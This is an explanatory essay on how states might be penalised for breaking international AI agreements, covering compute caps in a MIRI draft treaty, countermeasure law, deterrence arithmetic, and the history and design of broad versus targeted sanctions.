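# Penalties for States That Break AI Agreements, and How to Spare Their Populations

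## What AI agreements say about states that break them

An AI agreement is a commitment between states about how governments and firms develop or use artificial intelligence. Some of these agreements are declarations of principle. Others, so far only proposed, would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Diplomats call a state's failure to keep such a commitment noncompliance. In arms control and trade, the usual response is a penalty, meaning that other states impose a burden or withhold a benefit because of the failure. Economic sanctions are the best-known kind of penalty. Their best-known fault is collateral harm, in which people who had no say in the violation lose income, medicine or work, while the officials who ordered it often lose very little.

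Governments can put pressure on a state's whole economy or penalise only the officials, agencies and firms responsible for a breach. They can also cut off AI chips and rented computing power, withhold benefits that members of the agreement share, and help the state return to compliance. Nobody has yet used any of these measures against a state for breaking an AI agreement, partly because existing agreements contain almost no penalties for states. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other fields.

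### When the state itself is in breach

A company that trains a model without a required permit breaks the law of the country where it works, and a regulator there can fine it. A state breaks an agreement when it fails to meet an obligation to other states. The same event can be an offence by the company, a breach by the state, or both.

A state could break an AI agreement by carrying out an undeclared training run above a compute threshold. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A compute threshold is an amount above which an agreement's rules apply. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has one of the most detailed public rules of this kind. It appears on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the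 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Under Article IV of the draft, each state must ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international agency before they start. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the draft's limit.

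Suppose inspectors learn of such a run in an undeclared warehouse. If a government laboratory did it, the state itself broke the treaty. If a private firm did it and officials ignored it, the state broke its promise not to permit such runs. The case is harder if the firm also deceived its own government. The draft obliges states to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence on their territory, and international courts have tended to read duties to prevent as duties of diligence. In 2007, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide requires a state to do what it reasonably can, but does not make it responsible for every failure. On that reading, a government complies with the draft if it licenses and inspects its firms, then halts the run and reports it on discovery. The duty to report smaller runs in advance has no such allowance. Read literally,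 it puts a government in breach if a firm lies about a run of 10²³ FLOP.

This matters for penalties because a government that expects to be punished for violations it finds has a reason not to look for them or report them. It also matters because violations can be quick. The draft rates an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at 990 trillion operations a second. At full speed, ten thousand of them would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, and a thousand would take twelve days. Real training would perhaps take two or three times as long. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centres with at least about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones. Other states will therefore often learn of a violation after it is over. A penalty can then only discourage the next run or press the state to give up the model and the chips.

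### What governments have agreed so far

The toughest AI rules in force are those of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and they fall on companies. A firm that uses AI for a prohibited purpose risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3%. If a member state fails to enforce the Act, the European Commission can sue it under ordinary EU law, and the Court of Justice can order it to pay. This procedure applies only to the EU's 27 member states, which have accepted a common court.

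The closest thing to a worldwide AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. It commits its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. As of late October 2026 it was not in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified. According to the Council of Europe, the convention takes effect about three months after its fifth ratification, and three of the five must come from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

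Once the convention takes effect, each party will have to report to the others within two years and again after that. A conference of the parties will discuss the reports. States must settle disagreements about the text by negotiation or other peaceful means. The conference cannot fine a state, suspend its benefits or call for sanctions, and the convention does not cover national defence. Breaches could also be hard to establish, because each party chooses how to deal with private firms. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's principles to private firms, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

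Talks between the United States and China, the two states that matter most, have produced less text. In September 2026 the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official statements. By 11 November the plan for the next round, in Shenzhen, included sharing methods of testing AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

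Presidents Trump and Xi made a commitment of sorts on military AI when they met on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reports an understanding that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control. A breach of the understanding would be very hard to detect from outside, and Bessent described no inspections and no consequence for breaking it. He also kept it separate from the contest over chips, although the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week. The US therefore already imposes on China a measure that treaty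 drafters reserve as a penalty, without alleging that China broke any AI agreement.

### The penalty clauses of a draft treaty

Actual penalties appear only in proposals. The draft agreement on the If Anyone Builds It website spells them out, though its authors say that they are not policymakers and offer it as an illustration. It would set up an international agency with a 15-seat Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each hold a seat, and the other parties would elect the remaining ten members. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and nobody would have a veto.

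A complaint would move fast. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not satisfy, the complaining state can take the matter to the Council, which can order an inspection, and the accused must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council then finds a violation, Article XI, paragraph 3 offers it four measures:

- require more monitoring of the state's AI activities, or more restrictions on them
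- require the state to give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
- recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII

The Council can *require* monitoring and the surrender of chips, but it can only *call for* sanctions and *recommend* Protective Actions, so individual governments decide whether to carry those out. *If Anyone Builds It* traces the arrangement to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the conference of all member states can recommend collective measures and bring grave cases before the UN General Assembly and Security Council. A state that hid a data centre may still refuse to hand over its contents after a Council vote, and the only response is to move to the next measure on the list.

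Protective Actions are the treaty's most severe response. They include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military action to disable AI hardware. Any party may take them, alone and without a prior vote, on "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The draft presents them as a last resort, and outside emergencies states should first try trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A state that acts must publish what it is targeting, why, and the conditions on which it will stop. It may not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime, and it must stop once the agency certifies that the dangerous work has ceased. The Council reviews each action afterwards and can treat an unnecessary or disproportionate one as a violation.

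The definitions in Article II widen this considerably. Any AI development that breaks the limits of Article IV without the agency's authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence." The warehouse run of a few times 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the scale of a model that anyone could download in early 2025, would therefore meet the condition for Protective Actions on its size alone. Such actions must still be necessary and proportionate, but the presumption puts the burden of proof on the accused, and the exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations" is wide when a run can finish in days.

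Under the clause on civilians, states are to keep damage to bystanders and essential services as small as they can, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements." Both qualifications favour the state that acts. The more serious gap for the population of a penalised state is that the clause belongs to Article XII and, on its natural reading, covers only Protective Actions. Sanctions under Article XI have no such clause. The article contains no humanitarian exemption for food and medicine and does not fix when sanctions must end. The draft therefore places more careful limits on a strike on a data centre than on an embargo of the country around it, although sanctions come earlier in the sequence and can reach far more people. The drafters probably regarded sanctions as the mild option. An annex could fix this.

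A state remains open to Protective Actions even after it withdraws from the treaty. To withdraw, it must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, remove its large chip clusters or make them unusable.

The 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues, from MIRI's technical governance team, is a separate text. Its Articles XI and XII are nearly word for word the same, but the body that applies them is very different. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus, with no exception for a member accused of a violation. A finding against either country would need that country's own vote, so in practice Article XI could penalise only other states. The two powers would have to handle each other's violations under Article XII, which lets each act on its own evidence and whose later review also needs both votes. Scher and colleagues defend this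 arrangement as a reflection of where power over AI lies, and they may well be right that neither government would sign anything else. They spell out Protective Actions, which similar treaties leave unsaid, because they think explicit terms deter better and are harder to abuse. However, many governments would hesitate to sign a text that is explicit about what they prefer to leave vague.

Research on AI agreements has mostly studied problems other than penalties. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and divide an agreement into its rules, the institutions that settle disputes and penalise violations, and the technical means of checking and enforcing compliance, such as chip tracking. They examine only the technical means, a choice of scope that is typical of the research but does not show that the eight proposals lack penalties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit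 Frontier AI*, finds two views in the literature. In one, a violation leads to sanctions or referral to the Security Council, as under other treaties. In the other, the parties hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. Finke works from the first, more pessimistic view, and assumes that a great power would then comply mainly to protect its reputation.

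### Legal limits on penalties

Even without a penalty clause, a state harmed by a breach has remedies under general international law. Many of them need no special permission. For example, a government that never promised to sell chips to another country may stop selling them, an unfriendly but lawful step called retorsion. Some penalties would themselves break an obligation, such as a trade agreement or the duty to respect the immunity of a foreign central bank's reserves. International law permits these only as countermeasures, meaning responses to another state's breach.

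The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as existing law. Under Article 49, a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the breach, and only to bring it back into compliance, not to punish it. The measures should be reversible as far as possible. Article 50 forbids countermeasures that involve force or affect the protection of fundamental human rights. Article 51 requires them to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking account of the gravity of the breach. Under Article 52, the injured state must first call on the other to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Article 53 requires countermeasures to end as soon as the other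 state complies.

Article 54 leaves open whether states that were not themselves injured may join in countermeasures. This matters less for a cap on training, because the Commission counts every party as injured when a breach radically changes the position of all the others, giving a disarmament treaty as an example. There is a good case for treating a cap on dangerous AI the same way. The rule would not cover a human rights agreement such as the Council of Europe's convention, because one state's failure to protect its citizens from a biased algorithm does not change the other parties' duties.

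Two of these rules fit AI badly. The ban on force excludes the harsher Protective Actions from counting as countermeasures. The MIRI drafts invoke self-defence under the UN Charter instead, but few international lawyers would accept that an undeclared training run is an armed attack or an imminent one. Proportionality is the harder problem, because a run that broke the limit and hurt nobody has caused no measurable injury. Someone who regards the limit as a precaution with a wide margin will see a minor breach and think broad sanctions absurd, while someone who believes, as MIRI does, that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone will find almost any measure short of war proportionate. The legal test cannot settle that disagreement, so states would have to settle it in advance by writing into the agreement which violations justify which penalties.

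Human rights law also limits sanctions, however grave the breach. In General Comment No. 8 (1997), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights considered how sanctions, including the embargo on Iraq, affect the rights to food, health, education and work. It started from the principle that people do not forfeit these rights because their leaders have broken international law. It observed that sanctions often disrupt supplies of food, medicine and clean water while strengthening the ruling elite, who profit from the black market. It also found humanitarian exemptions too narrow, since they seldom cover things like spare parts for a water system. States that impose sanctions should therefore take these rights into account when designing the measures, monitor their effects throughout, and respond to disproportionate suffering among vulnerable groups. The sanctioned government must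 still protect its people as far as it can.

A general comment is an authoritative reading of a treaty and does not bind states by itself. This one interprets the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which binds China, which ratified it in 2001, but not the United States, which signed it in 1977 and has never ratified it. The Commission drew on the comment when it explained Article 50, so the comment also has some weight in the general law of countermeasures. An AI agreement could remove doubt about whether these duties apply by writing them into its sanctions clause.

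### Four tests for a penalty

The legal rules and the draft clauses lead to four practical questions about any penalty for breaking an AI agreement.

Whether a penalty changes conduct is the hardest question to answer from history, because it depends on what the state would have done anyway. After a training run has finished, changed conduct might mean deleting the model, opening the site to inspectors or giving up the chips. Deterrence also counts, though a violation that never happened leaves no record.

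The harm counted against a penalty includes harm to people in the penalised state who had no part in the decision to break the agreement, and to people elsewhere, such as workers at a supplier or patients of a hospital that rents the same computing power. It also includes unintended harm, for instance when banks refuse lawful payments for fear of breaking the rules.

To impose a penalty, somebody has to establish the breach, win whatever vote the agreement requires and control what the penalty withholds. Under the two-member council, a formal penalty on the United States or China cannot meet these conditions.

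A state gains nothing by complying if it expects sanctions to stay whatever it does. To lift a penalty, governments need a condition that outsiders can verify, and they must be willing and legally able to do so once the state has met that condition.

Taking away a violator's chips would spare most of its population and could be reversed by returning the chips, but it requires either the violator's cooperation or force. An embargo requires neither if enough trading partners join, but it affects everyone in the country.

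## The case for sanctions on the whole economy

Broad sanctions restrict a country's trade or finance as a whole. Their defenders can concede that they affect everyone in the country, but argue that only sanctions this large can deter a government from breaking an AI agreement. On this view, a government breaks an agreement when it expects to gain more than it loses, so other states must threaten a loss larger than the expected gain, and narrower sanctions cannot do that.

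### How large a penalty has to be

Let G be what a government expects to gain from a violation, p the chance that other states detect it, and C the cost of the penalty that follows. If the government weighs nothing else, the threat deters it when

p × C > G

which means that C must be greater than G divided by p. The economist Gary Becker reasoned about crime in much the same way in 1968. If the police catch half of all thieves, a thief must expect to lose more than twice what he steals.

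If a secret training run is worth $100 billion to a state and inspectors have an even chance of finding it, a penalty must cost the state more than $200 billion to deter the run. If the run is worth $1 trillion, the penalty must cost more than $2 trillion.

| Economy | Yearly output (GDP), dollars | Penalty of 200 billion, as share of a year's GDP | Penalty of 2 trillion, as share of a year's GDP |
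|---|---|---|---|
| Small (a little below Kenya) | 100 billion | 200% | 2,000% |
| Middling (roughly Canada or Brazil) | 2 trillion | 10% | 100% |
| Large (roughly China) | 20 trillion | 1% | 10% |

Other states can spread the 200 billion dollar cost over ten years, which comes to 20% of GDP a year for the small economy, 1% for the middling one and 0.1% for the large one. An embargo could plausibly impose that cost on the middling economy. If the country sells a quarter of its output abroad, it earns 500 billion dollars a year from exports. If the embargo stops half of those sales, and the idle workers and factories produce half as much value at home, the country loses 125 billion a year. Its losses then pass 200 billion in just over a year and a half. If other states instead froze ten million dollars belonging to each of a thousand officials, they would freeze 10 billion, a twentieth of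 what the inequality requires.

The penalty needed could easily be larger. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI warns that governments may see a very large upside in AI. He contrasts Nvidia's stock market value of 4 trillion dollars with the roughly 10 billion dollar market for CFCs, the ozone-destroying gases that states agreed to phase out in 1987. Company value and market sales are different measures, but 100 billion may well be too low an estimate of the gain. The probability p also depends on whether other states act once they detect a violation. If there is an even chance that they will, p falls to one quarter and the penalty must exceed 400 billion.

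Similar arguments already appear in debates about powerful states. In *Sanctions Against the Russian War* (2022), van Bergeijk argues that targeted sanctions were unlikely to change the Kremlin's calculations, and that the EU could change them only by regaining its reputation for strong sanctions. He argues that the EU lost that reputation because its measures in 2014 were weak. In the inequality, this loss is a fall in p.

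### The argument from stakes

Some defenders of broad sanctions would accept even severe economic hardship, because they think a violation could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, a risk they call unacceptable. They point out that governments impose strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry.

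A rough calculation shows why this argument persuades people. About 8 billion people are alive, so a violation that raised the chance of extinction by one in a thousand would cause 8 million deaths in expectation. An embargo that prevented the violation but killed 100,000 people would be the better choice. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most therefore gave a lower figure, but the argument does not depend on 10%, because even a 1% chance of extinction would mean 80 million expected deaths.

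The case for an embargo depends on how far it lowers the risk. An embargo with one chance in twenty of stopping the violation would prevent 400,000 expected deaths rather than 8 million. If the violation adds only one in a million to the risk, the same embargo would prevent 400 of 8,000 expected deaths, and killing 100,000 people to do so would be a disaster. A training run at the treaty's threshold is probably closer to this second case, since anyone could download a model of that size in early 2025. Scher replies that nobody knows where the danger begins, and compares further progress to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. That uncertainty is a good reason to set a low limit, but a weaker reason to impoverish a country for each breach, unless one unpunished breach would lead other states to give up the limit.

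### Where the proposals put sanctions

Scher and colleagues place economic sanctions ahead of force, and also propose them as pressure on states that decline to join, even if those states have broken no promise. A coalition led by the United States and China would offer reluctant governments security and access to AI infrastructure, and could use sanctions where those incentives failed.

Barnett (2026), also of MIRI, gives economic pressure a narrower role in *The Closing Window*. He thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might manage a few states that refuse to let others track their AI chips, but that tracking could become infeasible once such states hold enough untracked hardware. He holds that states must believe both that others will detect a violation and that consequences will follow, which are the two parts of p. He worries that leaders may be unwilling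 to commit themselves, but expects that those frightened enough to restrain their own AI programmes would also follow through against others.

Neither proposal says whether the sanctions should cover a whole economy. Scher comes closer in his talk, where he suggests treating violators, and non-members that pursue dangerous AI, as pariah states "the same way we do with North Korea". But Scher and colleagues observe that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. A regime that believes a weapon will keep it in power values G more than almost any trade it could lose.

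### Does hardship turn people against their government?

An older theory holds that shortages across an economy make people angry, that they blame their rulers, and that the rulers give way or fall. According to *A Century of Economic Sanctions* (Wallensteen, 2000), many people concluded after 1918 that the Allied blockade had beaten Germany by breaking its "home front" while its armies were still undefeated. So the founders of the League of Nations gave sanctions an important place in its covenant.

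Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist, tested this against Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. In November 1965 its white minority government declared independence from Britain, which had insisted on progress towards majority rule. Britain imposed sanctions, and the UN followed with mandatory sanctions in 1966. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, spoke of success in "weeks", but Wallensteen notes that the Rhodesian leader, Ian Smith, stayed in power for 14 years.

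Galtung visited two months after the declaration and interviewed mostly businessmen and politicians. In *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (1967), he argued that sanctions can pull a society together. Shops in the capital displayed posters of determined men in uniform tightening their belts, and newspapers printed photographs of Smith on a bicycle. The white opposition, perhaps 20,000 people, were mainly bankers, lawyers, teachers, industrialists and journalists. They lost prestige to the farmers, who fed the country and supported the regime. Censorship was mild, but because of it opponents could not have known if they were the majority. Galtung saw a parallel with the bombing of cities in the Second World War, which was also meant to break civilian morale.

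Galtung also noticed that the penalty arrived slowly. Norway exempted contracts signed before 27 November, and its trade with Rhodesia rose sharply after the declaration of independence before it fell. He compared this to rewarding a child for misbehaviour at breakfast and punishing it in the afternoon. If a state broke an AI agreement in a matter of days, the same delay would be proportionately worse.

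Defenders of broad sanctions have two replies. One is that the penalty on Rhodesia was too small. The Cato Institute (1985) cites an estimate by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott that sanctions cost the country 130 million dollars a year, or 29 dollars per person. But the average Rhodesian income was then only a few hundred dollars a year, so the loss was probably close to a tenth of income. As a share of income, Rhodesia therefore lost about as much every year as the middling economy in the table loses once.

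The other reply is that Galtung generalised from a bad period. In a 2026 essay, Gerald Schneider compares sanctions from 1949 to 2023 and suggests that their limited success during the Cold War partly explains Galtung's pessimism. Schneider also finds support for Galtung's hypothesis that sanctions by international organisations work better than those of a single state, which helps the case for penalties under an AI treaty, provided that its members join in. Galtung did not change his mind. In *Economic sanctions* (2006), first written in 1993, he argued that UN sanctions on Yugoslavia had prolonged the war by uniting its people, because even the democratic opposition thought the sanctions unjust.

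People can rationally rally around a bad government. Baliga and Sjöström (2023), in *Optimal Compellence*, model a foreign power that may be hostile or benign. The leader of the sanctioned country knows which, but the citizens do not. The leader may also have selfish reasons to refuse to comply, such as prestige. Citizens revolt only if they think the leader refused for selfish reasons and not because of a real foreign threat. An embargo makes them poorer and angrier, but it can also persuade them that the foreign power is hostile. In this model, broad measures work best where an uprising has a good chance of success, which favours using them against democracies. Targeted measures tend to do better against authoritarian states, where uprisings usually fail.

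Adding targeted sanctions to an embargo can even weaken it, because citizens who see their leaders suffer too have more reason to think those leaders are defending the country. Baliga and Sjöström explain Smith's bicycle this way.

Citizens of a country under embargo cannot easily judge whether the limit on AI training protects everyone or preserves the lead of the states that enforce it. A Chinese citizen who has watched Washington restrict chip sales for years, for reasons unconnected with any treaty, would have grounds to suspect that it preserves their lead.

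### Whether citizens may be made to pay

Harm to civilians is often the means by which an embargo works, not a side effect. An air strike on a data centre would achieve its purpose even if nobody were hurt, but an embargo meant to provoke a revolt works only if ordinary people suffer enough to act. Critics object that such an embargo uses people as instruments against their own rulers, which the philosopher Immanuel Kant's principle of treating people as ends forbids.

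One reply is that citizens share in what their state does. They pay for it and often support it, and they would benefit if a secret training run made the country richer or stronger. When a state owes compensation for a wrong, its taxpayers already pay, including those who opposed the policy. Wallensteen argues that some leaders represent whole groups, as Smith represented white Rhodesians, so removing or punishing the leader alone may only bring a more hardline successor. In such cases, sanctions have to change the group's thinking.

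This argument justifies imposing some costs on some people. Those who would have shared the profits of a violation have little complaint about losing those profits, but that does not justify depriving them, or a child, of medicine. Rhodesia's black majority had almost no vote and no part in the decision that led to sanctions, which was made largely to preserve that exclusion. Even in a democracy, voters cannot be responsible for a laboratory their government hid from them, except in the thin sense that they elected that government. The argument from stakes supports broad sanctions better here because it does not require the victims to be guilty. It does require evidence that the embargo will probably work and that nothing gentler would.

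### What the view depends on

The inequality counts the cost to the country, but deterrence depends on the part that leaders feel. If they would keep the whole 100-billion-dollar gain as power or prestige but feel only a tenth of the country's loss, the penalty must exceed 2 trillion dollars, a full year's output for the middling economy. Von Soest (2023) reports in *How Authoritarian Regimes Counter International Sanctions Pressure* that sanctions win concessions from democracies more often than from authoritarian governments, which control public debate and can blame foreigners for shortages. About three-quarters of the countries under UN, US or EU sanctions are authoritarian. Peksen (2022) finds that when hardship leads people to protest, most sanctioned governments respond with more violence.

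Even without a revolt, hardship can hurt leaders by reducing tax revenue or ruining their supporters' businesses. Whether they then give in depends largely on what other states demand. Wallensteen thinks sanctions, along with military defeats, helped bring Yugoslavia to accept the 1995 Dayton peace agreement for Bosnia, which did not threaten the government in Belgrade. Smith, by contrast, had to give up minority rule, and with it his own power. A demand to stop a training run or admit inspectors looks more like Dayton, unless the government believes it needs AI to stay in power.

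The other condition is that nobody can cut G more cheaply. If inspectors could find 90 percent of violations, the necessary penalty would fall from 200 billion dollars to about 111 billion. If other states could remove 90 percent of the gain, for example by taking the chips before the run finished, a penalty of 20 billion would be enough, and sanctions on the firms and agencies involved might suffice.

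How much of the gain penalties can remove depends on when they are imposed. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy has been deleted. Seizing the data centre after training would therefore leave the state with much of the gain. An embargo imposed after training would face the same difficulty, because the state could not prove that it had met a demand to delete the model.

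## The case for sanctions on officials, agencies and firms

An embargo affects a country's leaders only through the harm it does to the population, if it affects them at all. Defenders of targeted sanctions want to penalize the leaders directly. Other states would freeze the foreign bank accounts of those who ordered a violation, refuse them entry, and stop dealing with the agencies and firms that carried it out, while continuing to trade with the rest of the country.

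The moral argument is that people should be punished only for what they did or decided. The law of war obliges soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and Millar and Tilahun (2026) propose a convention on humane sanctions that would apply the same rule to governments when they design sanctions.

The practical argument is that a penalty that is tiny beside a country's economy may still weigh on the few people who decide. If an embargo costs a country of 100 million people 200 billion dollars, the average person loses 2,000 dollars. A minister with ten million dollars in a foreign bank loses 5,000 times as much when the bank freezes it. *Making Targeted Sanctions Effective* (Wallensteen, Staibano and Eriksson, 2003) argues that leaders will take sanctions seriously only if they personally feel them, for example in their bank accounts or travel plans. A foreign asset freeze does not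 affect a minister who keeps his money at home.

### Interlaken, Bonn-Berlin and Stockholm

In the early 1990s the UN Security Council imposed comprehensive sanctions on Iraq, the former Yugoslavia and Haiti. The suffering of Iraqis persuaded many governments to look for narrower sanctions. Between 1998 and 2003 Switzerland, Germany and Sweden each brought together officials, academics and other experts to work out how these would work in detail.

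Switzerland first worked on financial sanctions. At seminars in Interlaken in 1998 and 1999, experts drafted standard wording for them and listed the laws each country would need. Standard wording matters because a sanctioned person can otherwise move money to whichever country defines "funds" most narrowly. Switzerland presented the resulting manual at the UN Security Council's *4394th meeting* (2001), where its observer stressed that banks must know who really benefits from an account. He also conceded that financial measures alone would not force a government to change course.

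Germany held meetings in Bonn and Berlin, ending in December 2000, on the design of arms embargoes and bans on travel and flights. *Design and Implementation of Arms Embargoes and Travel and Aviation Related Sanctions* (Brzoska, 2001) prints the model resolutions the meetings produced. The drafters extended arms embargoes to brokers, who arrange sales between other parties, and urged states to confiscate the profits of anyone who broke an embargo. They disagreed about whether a travel ban should cover a leader's children, who make no decisions but whose inconvenience may influence a parent. Brzoska admits that such measures had often had little or no visible effect. In the preface, Joschka Fischer, the German foreign minister, writes that a sanction should secure compliance, not punish. Article 49 sets the same rule for countermeasures.

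Sweden took its turn in 2002 and focused on implementation. Hans Dahlgren, its state secretary for foreign affairs and a former chair of the UN's sanctions committee on Sierra Leone, told the Security Council that he had stood on the border with Guinea and seen how easily smugglers could break the oil embargo by taking another road through the jungle. The Stockholm meetings drew 123 people from 35 countries. The report by Wallensteen and colleagues offers a model sanctions law in two versions, one for common law countries and one for civil law countries. It also suggests lengthening a list of targets step by step, so that people not yet on it have a reason to press for compliance.

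None of these texts is binding, and practice was already shifting towards targeted sanctions. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012), a study by more than forty scholars and officials, classifies every UN sanctions programme begun since 1994 as targeted, though it includes oil embargoes in that category. The Security Council first listed an individual, Osama bin Laden, in 2000, according to *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2025). *Sanctions as a Tool of Economic Statecraft* (McMaster, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of people and organisations under US sanctions rose ninefold between 2000 and 2021.

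### What the measures do

An asset freeze stops a named person or organisation from using money and other property. The owner of a frozen house still owns it but cannot sell it. Banks do most of the work by checking their customers against the list of sanctioned names. The UN allows exceptions for basic expenses such as food and rent.

A travel ban bars a listed person from entering or passing through the states that impose it. The Bonn-Berlin drafters preferred this to a visa ban because it seemed to apply more widely. A visa ban misses anyone who doesn't need a visa. A travel ban costs governments little, and matters most to people who send their children to school abroad or go there for medical treatment.

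An arms embargo forbids the sale of weapons to a country or an armed group. Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (*Sanctions Sans Commitment*, 2002) consider it the model smart sanction because it denies rulers and their armies the means to do harm while leaving ordinary trade alone. The nearest equivalent for AI is an embargo on chips.

A ban on dealing with a named firm can be total, so that nobody may pay or supply it, or it can be narrow. The US Entity List, for example, requires a licence to sell certain American goods to the foreign firms on it, but those firms may still buy other things.

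The Targeted Sanctions Consortium ranks sanctions by how well they avoid affecting people other than their targets. Asset freezes and travel bans on named people and firms are the most precise, followed by diplomatic sanctions, arms embargoes, bans on commodities such as diamonds, bans on flights or shipping, and finally restrictions on oil or finance, which affect nearly everyone. "Targeted" is therefore a matter of degree, and a government's promise of targeted sanctions is vague until it names the measures.

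### Coercing, constraining and signalling

The consortium distinguishes three purposes of sanctions, adapting a scheme by the political scientist Francesco Giumelli. Sanctions can coerce a target into doing what other states demand. They can constrain it by denying it the money, goods or knowledge it needs for the forbidden activity. They can also signal to the target, and to others who might be tempted, that it has broken a rule.

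The listing of bin Laden worked better as a signal than as coercion or constraint. The Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, had refused to hand him over for trial before he was listed, and they kept refusing afterwards. The listing also did not constrain al-Qaeda enough to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. But it had put on record that governments must deny him money, and when they wanted to act against his network after the attacks, a list and a committee already existed.

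Suppose other states freeze the foreign accounts of a laboratory that trained an AI model illegally. The government still keeps the model, so the freeze has not coerced it into compliance. But the laboratory now has more trouble renting servers abroad and buying spare parts, which may delay its next training run by a year. A travel ban on its chief scientist, who seldom leaves the country, would not constrain the scientist or the laboratory. It may, however, make scientists elsewhere who hope to work abroad hesitate to join similar projects.

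These purposes also need penalties of different sizes. A coercive penalty has to satisfy p × C > G. A penalty meant to constrain can be worth imposing even if it falls far below that level, because it only has to make the next violation slower or more expensive.

### How a name gets onto a list

The UN's fullest procedure for listing people is used by the committee that sanctions members of al-Qaeda and ISIL (Islamic State). The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023) set it out. A state proposes a name, if possible after asking the person's home country for information. It supplies identifying details and a statement of case, which gives the reasons for the listing and the kind of evidence behind them. The person need not have been charged with or convicted of a crime, because the sanctions are meant to prevent harm.

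The proposal then goes to the committee, which includes all fifteen members of the Security Council. If nobody objects within ten working days, the name goes on the list. A member that wants more time can put the proposal on hold, normally for up to six months, after which the name is listed unless a member objects. A single lasting objection blocks the listing unless the full Council takes up the matter, in which case the five permanent members have vetoes.

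Early sanctions lists were carelessly compiled. In testimony to Canada's parliament published by openparliament.ca, the sanctions scholar Sue Eckert recalled an entry with only a country and the name "Big Freddy". The listing form now has fields for dates of birth, passport numbers and addresses. Without these details, banks freeze the accounts of people who share a target's name.

### Kadi and the way off the list

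In 2000 the UN had no procedure for removing a name from its sanctions list. From 2002 a listed person could ask his own government to take up the case with the government that had proposed the listing, but this was little use if his government was unwilling. The problem became public when the committee listed three Swedish citizens of Somali origin over their links to a money-transfer network, and Sweden had to freeze their accounts.

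The case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the committee listed in October 2001, forced a change. The EU froze his assets, as the UN required, without showing him any evidence. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him. It held that the EU had violated his rights to a hearing, to effective review by a court and to property, and that a UN resolution did not excuse this. The Court accepted that authorities may list someone without warning, since a warned person would move the money, but required them to give reasons soon afterwards.

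The EU sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons and kept the freeze. Its General Court annulled that decision too, and in 2013 the Court of Justice agreed, because the EU had produced no evidence for the allegations. By then the UN committee had removed him from its own list.

Biersteker and van den Herik describe a crisis of legitimacy, in which governments feared that European states would stop carrying out binding UN resolutions if their courts forbade them to. In response, the Security Council set up a Focal Point in 2006, an office that passed a listed person's request to the committee but could not judge it. In 2009 it created an Ombudsperson, who examines each case and makes a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless all fifteen members vote against it, which had never happened by January 2025.

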